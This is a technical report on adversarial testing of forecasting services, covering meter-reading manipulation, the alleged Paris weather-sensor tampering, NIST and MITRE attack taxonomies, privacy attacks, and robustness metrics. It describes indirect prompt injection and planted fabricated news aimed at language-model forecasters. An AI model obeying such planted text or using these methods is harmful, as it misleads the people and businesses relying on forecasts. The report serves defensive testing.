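# Testing deployed forecasting models against adversarial inputs

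## How forecasting services work and why someone would tamper with their inputs

A forecasting service is a forecasting model that outsiders use by sending it data or questions, usually through a programming interface (API). A supermarket chain might use one to decide how much milk to order, and an investor might use another to estimate the probability of an election result. The company that runs the service has little control over its inputs. Customers upload the data, or a meter produces it, or a stranger publishes a news article that the system later finds in a search. Anyone who can influence an input and would gain from a wrong forecast has a reason to tamper with it. Adversarial testing means tampering with inputs under controlled conditions, before an attacker does, to find out how far the forecasts move.

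This report considers two kinds of forecasting service. A numeric forecaster takes past values of a series, such as sales or temperatures, and predicts later values. A language-model forecaster uses a large language model to answer questions about future events, often after searching the news.

### From meter readings to a demand forecast

A hypothetical electricity retailer buys hourly demand forecasts from an API. Its customers' smart meters report their consumption every hour. Around noon each day, the retailer has to buy power for every hour of the following day. If its customers use more than it bought, the grid operator supplies the difference and charges the retailer for it, often at a much higher price.

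To get its forecast, the retailer adds up the meter readings and sends the service the last two weeks of hourly totals (336 numbers), called the input window. The retailer also specifies that the series is hourly and sets the horizon, which is how far ahead to forecast. At noon, a 36-hour horizon is enough to cover the whole of the next day. Many services also accept side information, such as a temperature forecast or a list of public holidays.

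The model behind the API is often a time-series foundation model, which is pretrained on many numeric series and can forecast a new one without further training. Nixtla sells access to one called TimeGPT. Amazon's Chronos models run on its cloud platform, SageMaker, and Google offers TimesFM inside its data warehouse, BigQuery. Anyone can download the parameters of Chronos and TimesFM, while Nixtla keeps TimeGPT's private. This difference affects how an attacker can compute an attack.

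The steps vary by model, but the software usually starts by rescaling the window, for example by dividing every value by the average size of the values, so that the model can treat a village and a city alike. It then cuts the rescaled series into short runs of consecutive values, called patches (TimesFM uses 32 values to a patch), and turns each patch into a vector. The first Chronos models instead rounded each value to one of a few thousand levels and handled the levels like words in a sentence. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models, then processes the whole sequence and produces values for the hours to come. Finally, the software undoes the rescaling and returns the forecast.

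Two features of this sequence help an attacker. First, the rescaling depends on the whole window, so a change to one reading slightly alters the rescaled values of all the others. Second, no step compares the readings with anything outside the request, so if the retailer sends totals that are two per cent too low, the model bases its forecast on those incorrect totals.

Suppose the retailer's customers will use 50 megawatt-hours (MWh) between six and seven tomorrow evening, but the service forecasts 45. The retailer buys 45 at a day-ahead price of €80 per MWh and has to pay €200 for each of the missing five. That is €120 more per MWh than it would have paid with an accurate forecast, so the error costs it €600.

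Someone else may profit when the retailer has to pay that bill. Suppose one of its customers is a cold-storage company that accounts for four per cent of its demand. The company's freezers can switch off for an hour without spoiling anything, so it also earns money by cutting its consumption when the grid is short of power. It earns more when the retailer has bought too little. It also owns the buildings where some of the meters are installed. But halving its own readings would lower the retailer's totals by only two per cent. Whether that is enough to matter depends on the model and on which hours the company picks.

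### From a question to a probability

The retailer might also want to know whether a large nuclear reactor, shut for repairs, will be running again before 1 March, since power prices depend on it. The retailer can't get that answer from a series of past values, so it uses a language-model forecaster.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how planted news affects such systems, sets out a five-step process that Halawi and colleagues designed and that it treats as representative of deployed systems. The user supplies a yes-or-no question, some background, and the criteria that will decide the answer. The system then

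1. writes search queries, perhaps for the reactor's name together with "restart" or "inspection";
2. retrieves the top-ranked articles published before the date of the forecast;
3. rates each article for relevance and keeps the best;
4. summarises those;
5. has the language model reason its way from the summaries to a probability several times over, and takes the median.

If five runs give 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95, the service returns the median, 0.60. Using the median limits the effect of one outlying run. It protects much less against a false article, because all five runs start from the same summaries. Some newer systems let the model decide after each search what to look for next. This makes the path from question to answer harder to predict, but the material still comes from the search results.

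The input that an outsider can reach here is the news. The retailer writes the question and may trust the provider entirely, but neither of them wrote the articles. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested five leading models on real market news with a fabricated article added. It points out that the wide search behind these systems' good forecasts also makes them depend on every retrieved article being authentic. An attacker may need only a website to put something in front of a language-model forecaster, whereas adding something to a numeric forecaster's input generally requires access to a meter, a database or a data feed.

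### Kinds of forecast and how to score them

A point forecast is a single number, such as 50 MWh of electricity demand between six and seven. A probabilistic forecast also indicates how uncertain the prediction is. Numeric forecasters usually do this with quantiles. A 10 per cent quantile of 46 and a 90 per cent quantile of 55 mean that the forecast gives a one-in-ten chance that demand will be below 46 and the same chance that it will be above 55. For a yes-or-no question, the probabilistic forecast is the probability of yes.

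The distinction matters for security because buyers act on different parts of a forecast. A cautious retailer that always buys up to the 90 per cent quantile will overspend if somebody widens the range, even if the middle of the forecast doesn't move.

Three error measures cover most of the experiments on these systems. For all three, lower is better and zero is perfect.

The *mean absolute error* (MAE) scores point forecasts by the average distance between forecast and outcome, whether the forecast is too high or too low. If the service forecasts 50 and 60 MWh for two hours and customers use 52 and 57, the errors are 2 and 3 MWh and the MAE is 2.5 MWh.

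The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) does the same job for a probabilistic forecast of a number. Write $F(z)$ for the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $y$ for the outcome. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where the term $\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}$ equals 1 when $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the squared gap between the forecast and what a perfectly certain, perfectly correct forecast would have been. A forecast that gives even chances to 50 and 60 MWh has $F=0.5$ everywhere between the two, so if customers use 60 its score is $0.5^2\times 10=2.5$ MWh. A point forecast of 55 would have scored 5, since for a forecast with no spread the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

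The *Brier score* for a yes-or-no question is $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the reactor restarts in time and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful reference point. Researchers often report calibration error alongside the Brier score. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the events it rated at 70 per cent happened.

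All of these compare a forecast with what happened later. A test of tampering also needs to compare the forecast after the attack with the clean forecast, which the same system gives from the unaltered input. This second comparison is needed because a forecast can be badly wrong without an attack, and an attack can make a forecast more accurate by luck.

### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, planted or chosen to change a model's output. For a forecasting service, that might be a lowered meter reading, a made-up news story, or a question worded to push the answer in one direction. Inputs also go wrong for many other reasons, three of which can produce inputs that look adversarial.

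Noise is the ordinary scatter in measurements, which arises when meters round their readings or clocks drift. These errors fall on both sides of the true value, so they largely cancel. A faulty sensor can make large errors, such as reporting zero for a week, but their size and timing have nothing to do with anyone's interests. When conditions change, forecasts can be wrong even though the data are correct, because the past is no longer a good guide. If a factory closes, for example, demand drops and the forecasts will run too high for a while.

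What sets an attack apart from noise is that somebody selected the changes, and this can count for much more than their size. Take the simplest possible forecaster, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the $n$ values in the window, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$. If every reading carries an independent random error with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, the forecast typically moves by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

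An attacker who may change each reading by at most $\varepsilon$ picks the direction of each change to suit its weight, and so moves the forecast by

$$\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i |w_i|.$$

With 336 equal weights of $1/336$, random errors of 1 MWh per reading shift the forecast by about 0.05 MWh. An attacker who moves every reading by 1 MWh in the same direction shifts it by the full 1 MWh, about eighteen times as far. Foundation models are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but most of them behave roughly like one when the changes to a given window are small enough. A provider therefore learns little about how its model holds up against an attacker by testing it with random noise.

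Telling an attack from a fault is harder, because both can produce the same readings. A meter may under-report by ten per cent because its electronics are failing or because its owner has opened the case. Even deliberate tampering may not be aimed at the forecast. Someone who slows a meter to cut their electricity bill also makes the retailer's forecasts less accurate, but only as a side effect, and has no reason to pick the hours when tampering would harm the forecasts most.

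### The temperature spikes at Charles de Gaulle airport

French authorities have been investigating a case that suggests someone would falsify a measurement for a modest sum. Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where people bet on future events, including the highest temperature in a given city on a given day. It settled its Paris temperature bets on the readings of a single station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The station belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service.

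On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026 the station's temperature readings jumped by 4°C and 5°C, according to the station data in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each jump produced that day's highest reading. On 15 April the temperature reading had fallen from 18.8°C in the late afternoon to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in twelve minutes. Humidity fell sharply at around the same time.

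Several people had bet on such an outcome. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* reports that one user staked 735 dollars on a high of 21°C on 6 April and won nearly 14,000. CNN's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* gives the winning temperature as 22°C. The bet that drew the most attention came on 15 April. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader who bet 119 dollars that the temperature would rise past 18°C and made a profit of 21,398. Those odds imply a chance of about half a per cent. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the stake was twenty times the trader's usual one and that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. The trader later deleted the account.

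The instrument provides stronger evidence of tampering than a lucky bet, which proves nothing by itself because in a market with enough traders someone will always hold the long shot. After its technicians inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. The agency based the complaint on sensor data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", according to a statement printed by DL News. It has not described those findings publicly. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, was among those who reported the readings. He told DL News that weather alone does not cause a sharp jump at one station that is absent from every neighbouring one.

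Any explanation of how someone might have done it is a guess. The popular theory, from weather enthusiasts and bettors on internet forums, is that someone used a battery-powered hairdryer. Hallali thought a portable heat source held near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough, which makes the theory plausible but isn't evidence for it.

From 19 April Polymarket used a different station, at Paris-Le Bourget airport. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) reported that it neither cancelled the earlier contracts nor refunded the losers. On 4 May the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation and gave it to the national police office for cybercrime. The French gambling regulator, the ANJ, gave that date in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), its July announcement that internet providers must block Polymarket in France. The ANJ said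 only that the sensors "may have been hacked". It added that the case had exposed the platform's lack of identity checks, which makes it harder to find out who was behind a winning account.

So the tampering remains an allegation. The readings decided who got paid on bets, and nobody has shown that they corrupted any model's predictions. But the same readings could easily have affected forecasts. A numeric forecaster that received them that evening would have had an input window ending in a 5°C jump. If the spike was false, it would also have distorted scoring. A forecaster that had given a high of 22°C a probability of 0.01 would have been right about the weather but still received a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible.

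Hallali says he spotted the anomaly quickly because he watches that station closely for his insurance clients. He could also compare its readings with those from neighbouring stations and with the humidity record. The electricity retailer's query contains only hourly totals summed across thousands of meters, so the forecasting service cannot make such comparisons.

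## Which attacks matter for a given service

Researchers have described dozens of attacks on machine-learning systems, but most would gain an attacker nothing at any one forecasting service, so testers have to choose which ones to try. Two US organisations publish catalogues of attacks, although neither fits forecasting perfectly.

### The NIST taxonomy

One catalogue of attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, dates from March 2025. It sorts AI systems into predictive ones, which output a category or a number, and generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. A numeric forecaster is predictive. A language-model forecaster is generative, even though its answer is a single probability. Time-series foundation models predict numbers,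 but, much as with generative models, one organisation pretrains the model on data from many sources and others deploy it.

The taxonomy covers three families of attack on predictive systems. Evasion attacks alter an input to a trained model. Poisoning attacks interfere with training, through the data or the model's parameters. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model.

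Generative systems are vulnerable to most of these attacks and also to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into the text that a language model reads. This works because the model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. The attacker may be the user or, in indirect prompt injection, a third party who plants the instructions in a web page or document. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a component, such as a pretrained model, before the provider obtains it.

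Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability makes the service slow or useless, one on integrity makes it produce the output the attacker wants, and one on privacy reveals something confidential. For generative systems they add misuse, getting a model to produce things its owner has forbidden, but this matters little in forecasting.

Some attackers can only send queries, while others can change inputs, training data, source code or parameters. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack they know everything about it, in a black-box attack they can at most send queries and see the answers, and gray-box attacks fall between the two.

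The table describes the main categories as events at a forecasting service. Its last column gives the nearest entry in the other catalogue, MITRE ATLAS.

| NIST category | What it could look like | What the attacker needs | Nearest ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A business lowers its own meter readings so that its electricity retailer gets a forecast that is too low | Control of some input values | Evade AI Model; Erode AI Model Integrity |
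| Availability poisoning | A competitor uploads junk series to a provider that retrains on uploads, and every customer's forecasts get worse | Control of some training data | Erode Dataset Integrity |
| Targeted or backdoor poisoning | A trader adds altered series to a public dataset so that models trained on it underestimate demand in one region, or after one particular pattern | Control of some training data and, for the pattern, of inputs too | Poison AI Model |
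| Supply-chain poisoning | Someone publishes a doctored copy of a popular forecaster and a provider deploys it | Control of the parameters before deployment | Poison AI Model |
| Membership inference | A rival checks whether a certain factory's consumption was in the training data | Queries, plus the factory's series | Exfiltration via AI Inference API |
| Model extraction | A user sends thousands of series, saves the forecasts and trains a copy on them | Queries | Extract AI Model |
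| Energy-latency attack | A user floods the service with the largest requests it accepts | Queries | Cost Harvesting; Denial of AI Service |
| Direct prompting | A user words a question so that a language-model forecaster reveals its hidden instructions | Queries | Prompt injection |
| Indirect prompt injection | Someone hides the instruction "answer 95 per cent" in an article that the forecaster will retrieve | Control of a page the model reads | Prompt injection |

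Two of these translations are only approximate. Vassilev and colleagues define evasion in terms of classifiers, where an attack succeeds if it changes the predicted label, and their list of common data types omits time series. Because a forecast has no label, the tester has to decide how large a shift counts as a successful attack.

Planting a fabricated news article takes the same capability as indirect prompt injection, but the article need not contain any instructions. A filter that looks for hidden commands will not catch an article that only makes false claims.

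### What MITRE ATLAS adds

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. The catalogue is arranged by the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to damage. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* puts the May 2026 release at about 101 techniques and 57 case studies.

The case studies are the most useful part for a tester because they show how attackers combine techniques. CyberDefenders describes one in which Microsoft's red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses) targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources automatically. The team queried the model until they could build a working copy. Then they found inputs that the copy mishandled and sent them to the real model, which approved requests it should have refused.

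Since September 2025, ATLAS has also given each technique a maturity level that reflects the evidence for it, starting at "feasible" for techniques that have worked in research (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). Users can now filter the catalogue by maturity, and MITRE updates it monthly (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). A provider with a small testing budget could reasonably start with techniques that somebody has used outside a laboratory.

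Forecasting services may give too little attention to attacks that are tested in advance. *Craft Adversarial Data*, a page in MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, that reprints the ATLAS definition, notes that an attacker with API access can check that an attack works and use it later. Since anyone can usually buy a subscription to a forecasting service, an attacker could rehearse on their own account, and the victim's account would show nothing unusual until the day of the attack.

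The entries for the attack itself fit less well. MITRE D3FEND's *Evade AI Model* is about stopping a model from correctly identifying something, such as malware. *Erode AI Model Integrity* is closer, since the attacker uses adversarial inputs to degrade a model's performance. But the stated aim is to make the victim lose confidence in the system, while an attacker who profits from wrong forecasts wants the victim to keep trusting them.

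### Who controls the input, and who bears the loss?

Suppose a shop uploads its sales history to a forecasting service to decide how much stock to order, and nobody else sees the forecast. The shop could alter its history to make the forecast very wrong, but it would only end up with unsold goods. An experiment that attacks a forecaster in this way may reveal a real weakness in the model, but no customer has a reason to exploit it.

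Now suppose the same shop applies for a loan, and the bank decides how much to lend by using the service to forecast the shop's revenue from the history the shop supplies. The model and data are the same as before, but the shop now gains from a forecast that is too high, and the bank loses if it relies on that forecast.

Whether an attack on a forecast matters depends on who controls each input and who loses if the forecast is wrong. If they are the same person, testing for the attack is a low priority. The danger is greatest when the person who submits the data and the person who relies on the forecast want different things, as with a loan applicant and a lender.

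It also arises when the data come from third parties, such as meter owners or news publishers. Vassilev and colleagues observe the same about indirect prompt injection, where the victim is often the system's own user.

If the provider retrains its model on what customers upload, a corrupted query can also affect everyone's forecasts, even if its sender discards the answer. The real-world poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list all hit systems that kept learning from what outsiders sent them: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal.

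The electricity retailer from the earlier example can go through its inputs in this way. It chooses the horizon itself and loses money if it chooses badly, so it doesn't need to test for sabotage of its own settings. The temperature forecast comes from a weather company, which would only damage its own business by falsifying it. The model's parameters come from a developer that would similarly hurt its business by tampering with them, provided that the service uses the official copy.

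That leaves the meter readings, which come from thousands of customers. A single household is too small to noticeably change the total. The cold-storage company is large enough to examine more closely, and it gains from the shortfall the retailer has to pay for.

The news is the input to examine for the question about the reactor restart, because some of the people who write the articles, or can pay the writers, may hold contracts whose value depends on the price of power.

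### A threat model for the electricity retailer

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, can change and knows. It turns a vague worry about tampering into something a tester can simulate. For the demand forecast it might read:

> The attacker is a business that accounts for 4 per cent of the retailer's demand and owns the buildings where its meters are. It wants the forecast for 6 to 7 p.m. tomorrow to be too low. It can lower its own readings by up to half, in at most 24 of the 336 hours in the input window. It cannot change other customers' readings, or its own once the meter has sent them. It knows which model the service uses and can run a copy, but it does not know the other customers' readings. The attack succeeds if the forecast falls at least 1 MWh below the clean forecast.

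The same thing in symbols is useful to whoever writes the test. Let $x_t$ be the true total for hour $t$, $c_t$ the company's own consumption and $\delta_t$ the amount it hides. The service receives $x_t-\delta_t$, and the attacker looks for the values of $\delta_t$ that make the forecast for the chosen hour as low as possible, subject to

$$0\le\delta_t\le 0.5\,c_t,\qquad \delta_t\neq 0\ \text{in at most 24 hours}.$$

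These two limits are the perturbation budget. The first lets the company lower the total by up to about two per cent in any hour. The second exists because halving every reading for two weeks would also halve the company's electricity bill, which somebody would probably notice. It means the company has to choose its 24 hours well. Without it, the company could lower the total by two per cent in every hour of the window. If the software divides the readings in the window by their average size and multiplies the result by that average at the end, this would lower the forecast by two per cent, or 1 MWh on a forecast of 50.

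The threshold of 1 MWh is based on the retailer's costs. At the prices in the earlier example, each MWh the retailer fails to buy in advance costs an extra €120. A 1 MWh shortfall in one hour a day would cost about €44,000 over a year if prices never changed. Another buyer might set the threshold ten times higher, which would exclude some attacks from the test.

The lines about knowledge need to cover both the model and the input data. If the service runs Chronos or TimesFM, the company can download the same parameters and compute a white-box attack. With TimeGPT, it would have to work through the API or build an attack on another model that might also work on TimeGPT. In either case, it sees only four per cent of the consumption that makes up the input. NIST's categories describe what the attacker knows about the model, so they leave out this lack of data, which may be the larger obstacle.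 The company could estimate the rest from published figures for the whole grid, but an experiment in which the attacker sees the entire input window will overstate what the company can do.

The company might not have to tamper with a meter. It could run its freezers less in the evenings for a few days, which would give the retailer accurate readings but a misleading history of its electricity use. Inspecting the meters would not reveal this. The method is somewhat inconvenient for the company, and it counts as an attack only because the company intends to mislead the retailer.

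A threat model should also cover crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-website detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation.

This threat model excludes attackers who break into the retailer's database and rewrite everything. Such attacks are possible, but ordinary computer security deals with them, and NIST leaves them out of its taxonomy for the same reason.

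### Attacks that leave the forecast alone

Some attackers harm the provider, or the people whose data went into the model, by sending queries from their own accounts. They are not trying to make a forecast wrong, so a provider will not find these attacks by asking who loses from a wrong forecast and has to consider them separately.

The simplest attack is to use up the provider's computing power. MITRE D3FEND's *Cost Harvesting* distinguishes floods of light queries from small numbers of computationally heavy ones, and D3FEND's *Resource-Intensive Queries* notes that the heavy kind can be harder to spot. For a numeric forecaster, a heavy query might combine the longest permitted window and horizon with thousands of series. For a language-model forecaster, it might be a question that sets off a long series of searches. Delay can also hurt customers. The retailer has to buy its power around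 noon, so even a perfect forecast is useless to it at one o'clock. Limits on request size and on spending per account help, and a load test shows whether they work.

#### Copying a model through its API

In model extraction, an attacker queries a model many times and trains their own model to reproduce the answers. One motive, according to MITRE D3FEND's *Extract AI Model*, is to avoid paying for each query. Another is to prepare attacks on a private copy, as Microsoft's red team did.

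An attacker trying to copy a forecasting model can get a lot of data from each query. A classifier may return one label per query, whereas a 36-hour forecast with nine quantiles for each hour contains 324 numbers. Nobody needs to steal a public model such as Chronos or TimesFM, so the risk falls on providers that have private models or have fine-tuned a public one on their own data.

Vassilev and colleagues cite successful thefts of simpler models from several online services. They also cite proofs that exact extraction is impossible and that building even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally intractable in general. These proofs don't rule out useful copies, because an attacker needs only a copy that does well on the series they care about. Limiting the number of queries and monitoring for suspicious ones slow theft, but a determined attacker with enough resources can get around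 both.

#### Finding out whose data trained the model

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's or company's data was in the training set. In a medical study, the answer alone can reveal a diagnosis. For an electricity forecaster, it might reveal that a factory buys from a particular retailer. The attack relies on models tending to predict series they were trained on slightly better than other series.

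To judge whether a forecast is suspiciously good, the attacker trains "shadow models" that imitate the real one, some with the disputed series and some without it. If $s$ is the real model's error on the series, the attacker computes

$$\Lambda=\frac{p(s\mid \text{series in training})}{p(s\mid \text{series not in training})},$$

estimating both probabilities from the shadow models. Suppose their errors average 4 per cent with the series and 6 per cent without it, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An error of 4.5 per cent from the real model then gives $\Lambda\approx 2.7$, which is weak evidence of membership. But one customer supplies many stretches of data. Ten independent stretches with the same result would multiply to about 22,000.

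Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested this on recordings of brain activity (EEG) and on hourly electricity consumption in Portugal. They call the electricity customers households, but kept only those with an average load far above any ordinary home's, so the data are more relevant to businesses like the cold-storage company. For each dataset, they trained an LSTM (an older type of neural network) and the newer N-HiTS on data from 20 people or customers. Both models predicted 20 values from the previous 100.

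The attacker could only send queries but knew each model's architecture and training procedure. It trained 64 shadow models. In the "online" setting, it trained each one on a random half of a pool of 40 people, 20 real members and 20 outsiders. In the "offline" setting, it trained them only on people outside that pool. The table shows the share of members that the best attack identified. The threshold allowed no false alarms when identifying people or customers, and one in a thousand when identifying single records (one window and what followed it).

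| Data and forecaster | Person or customer, online | Person or customer, offline | Single record, online | Single record, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, N-HiTS | 100% | 42% | 23.3% | 2.4% |
| EEG, LSTM | 41% | 19% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 73% | 13% | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Electricity, LSTM | 38% | 9% | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The 73 per cent came from an attack that compares the seasonal pattern of the forecast with that of the true values. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (Koren, Goldsteen and colleagues, 2024) had introduced that comparison, and one for trends, in a study of six forecasters and medical recordings. The study reported improvements of 3 to 26 per cent over earlier attacks.

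The online figures are closer to what an auditor with the provider's cooperation could achieve than to what a stranger could, because few strangers would have a pool of 40 candidates that contained the entire training set. The figures are also imprecise. With only 20 outsiders in each run, a true false-alarm rate of several per cent could still produce no false alarms, and the 73 per cent figure has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points across five runs.

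The size of the training set also matters. On the electricity data, the attacks got weaker when Johansson and colleagues raised the number of customers from 10 to 40. A foundation model pretrained on a huge collection of series therefore probably leaks less about each one. The risk is likely greater when a provider fine-tunes such a model on the records of a few dozen clients.

#### Why privacy needs its own tests

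A robustness test changes an input and measures how much the forecast changes. A membership test compares the model's errors on unmodified series from inside and outside the training set, so the tester needs to know which series were in it. An extraction test counts how many queries it takes to build a copy that agrees with the original on new series.

Good results against one type of attack are little evidence of good results against the others. A service that returned the same forecast for every input would be perfectly robust, but anyone could copy it with a single query. Defences against one type of attack also don't reliably work against another. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence, limits membership inference by design. Vassilev and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee protection against model extraction, because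 it protects the training data rather than the model itself.

A provider that tests for membership only record by record may underestimate the risk to its customers. One attack on the EEG forecaster found only 7.4 per cent of individual training records, at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, but it identified every person in the training set.

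## How robustness is measured

Someone testing an image classifier can count how often an attack changes the label, but a forecast has no label, and some shifts in it are too small to matter. A shift of 0.1 MWh, for example, would barely affect the electricity retailer's costs. *Fre-CW* (2025) adapts a well-known attack on classifiers so that it brings a forecast as close as possible to a sequence of numbers the attacker has chosen.

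The cold-storage company also has to alter its readings before anyone knows tomorrow's demand, so it can't calculate the forecast's true error. It can instead push the forecast away from the clean forecast. Kortmann and Cramer (2026) did this with electricity price forecasts in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, after adding a little random noise to the clean forecast to stand in for the unknown truth. The noise also gives the attack a direction to follow at the start. Without it, the attack would begin at a distance of zero, where the squared error is flat.

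The tester, unlike the attacker, can wait for the outcome and compare the attacked forecast with both.

### Error increase and Relative Error Deviation

The simplest measure is the error increase, which is the attacked forecast's error minus the clean forecast's error. If an attack raises the retailer's MAE from 1 to 3 MWh, the increase is 2 MWh. This is easy to convert into a financial cost, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison between forecasts for a village and a city, because a city uses far more electricity.

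Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, therefore divide by the clean error. Their measure, Relative Error Deviation (RED), covers both untargeted attacks, which only try to make the forecast wrong, and targeted attacks, which steer it to a chosen result:

$$\mathrm{RED}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{E_{\text{attacked}}-E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}}+\kappa} & \text{(untargeted)}\\[2ex]\dfrac{E_{\text{clean}}-E_{\text{attacked}}}{E_{\text{clean}}+\kappa} & \text{(targeted)}\end{cases}$$

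$E$ is the distance between a forecast and a reference, and $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In a targeted attack, the reference is the result the attacker wants. If the attacker wants to move a forecast from 50 MWh to 45 MWh and gets it to 47 MWh, the distance shrinks from 5 to 2 and the RED is 0.6. Zero means the attack had no effect, and a higher value always means a more successful attack. A targeted attack can score at most 1, when it hits the target exactly, but an untargeted attack has no upper limit, so it makes no sense to average the two.

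For untargeted attacks, the paper is inconsistent about the reference. Its step-by-step algorithm uses the clean forecast, which would make $E_{\text{clean}}$ zero and the ratio enormous. But one published score is −0.01, which is impossible under that definition, so the scores must compare forecasts with the actual outcome. Anyone who reports a RED should say which reference they used.

The ratio can also mislead. If an attack raises one model's error from 2 to 6 per cent, the RED is 2. If it raises another's from 20 to 40 per cent, the RED is only 1, although the error has grown by 20 percentage points instead of 4. Zhang and colleagues warn that RED can overstate an attack when the clean error is very low. In their data, the clean error of Google's TimesFM was 2 per cent of the average value on a series of US births and 91 per cent on data from IT systems, so a RED of 1 would mean 2 extra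 percentage points of error on the births series and 91 on the IT data. They also found that long-range forecasts usually had lower REDs than short-range ones, and suggest that this may be because long-range forecasts are less accurate to begin with.

### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots the forecast error against the perturbation budget. Suppose the retailer is comparing two services and simulates the cold-storage company hiding a growing share of its consumption in 24 hours of the input window. The forecasts fall as follows:

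| Share of consumption hidden | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 MWh | 0.1 MWh |
| 20% | 1.0 MWh | 0.2 MWh |
| 50% | 1.2 MWh | 1.5 MWh |

Service B looks worse at the full budget, but a company that hid only a fifth of its consumption would reach the 1 MWh threshold with service A and fall far short of it with service B. A single average would conceal this difference. Zhang and colleagues average their main results over sixteen budgets. They also plot curves of the absolute error, because RED can exaggerate the effect of attacks on very accurate models.

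A curve can also reveal a badly computed attack. Any change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the greatest possible damage never falls as the budget grows. If the curve plots the quantity the attack tries to maximise and it turns downwards, the search has missed a more damaging change. Zhang and colleagues saw some targeted attacks get further from their target at high budgets and attributed this to oversteering. A better search would have kept the smaller change. Even a steadily rising curve shows only the damage one attack caused, unlike the guaranteed bounds that some defences provide.

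### Direction and shape

For a yes-or-no question, an attacker often wants to move the forecast across 0.5. Among forecasts that start on the opposite side from the attacker's, the reversal rate is the share that move to the attacker's side. For example, if an attacker wants "yes" on 100 questions, 60 of the clean forecasts might be below 0.5. If 45 of those 60 end up above 0.5, the reversal rate is 75 per cent. The other 40 are excluded because they were already on the attacker's side. *One Fabrication Is Enough* separately reports how many such forecasts stay there and calls this "amplification", a slightly misleading name because a forecast that doesn't change also counts.

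The reversal rate ignores how far a forecast moves. A move from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a reversal, but one from 0.05 to 0.45 doesn't, even though it could raise the price a trader would pay for a contract ninefold. *The Corroboration Illusion* therefore also reports the directional shift, which is the change in probability, counted as positive if it is in the direction the attacker wanted.

Numeric forecasts have a direction too. An investor who buys shares when the forecast slopes upwards and sells when it slopes downwards can lose money from a very small change in the forecast. Changing a predicted rise of 0.1 per cent to a fall of 0.1 per cent would make the investor sell instead of buy, but would barely affect MAE. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025) describes attacks on stock forecasts that target the slope for this reason.

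*TSFAdv*, a method for attacking forecasters through an API, compares whole trajectories in two ways. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets one series stretch or pause to line up with the other before adding up the differences. If $a$ and $b$ are the clean and attacked forecasts, the lowest cost of lining up the first $i$ values of $a$ with the first $j$ values of $b$ is

$$D(i,j)=|a_i-b_j|+\min\{D(i-1,j),\,D(i,j-1),\,D(i-1,j-1)\},$$

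and the DTW distance is the value of $D$ at the end of both series. Slope misalignment compares how steeply the two forecasts rise and fall. A simple version takes the change from each hour to the next in both forecasts and averages the absolute differences.

DTW distance and slope misalignment each miss some changes to a forecast. Suppose the clean forecast for five hours is 40, 40, 50, 40 and 40 MWh, and an attack moves the peak one hour earlier. The DTW distance is zero because the two series line up perfectly, but the retailer would buy 10 MWh too much in one hour and 10 MWh too little in the next. Slope misalignment would detect this shift, but it would miss an attack that lowered every hour by 2 MWh, since the slopes would stay the same. Both measures help describe how an attack changed a forecast, but neither can replace a measure of what the attack cost.

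### What the attack changes in practice

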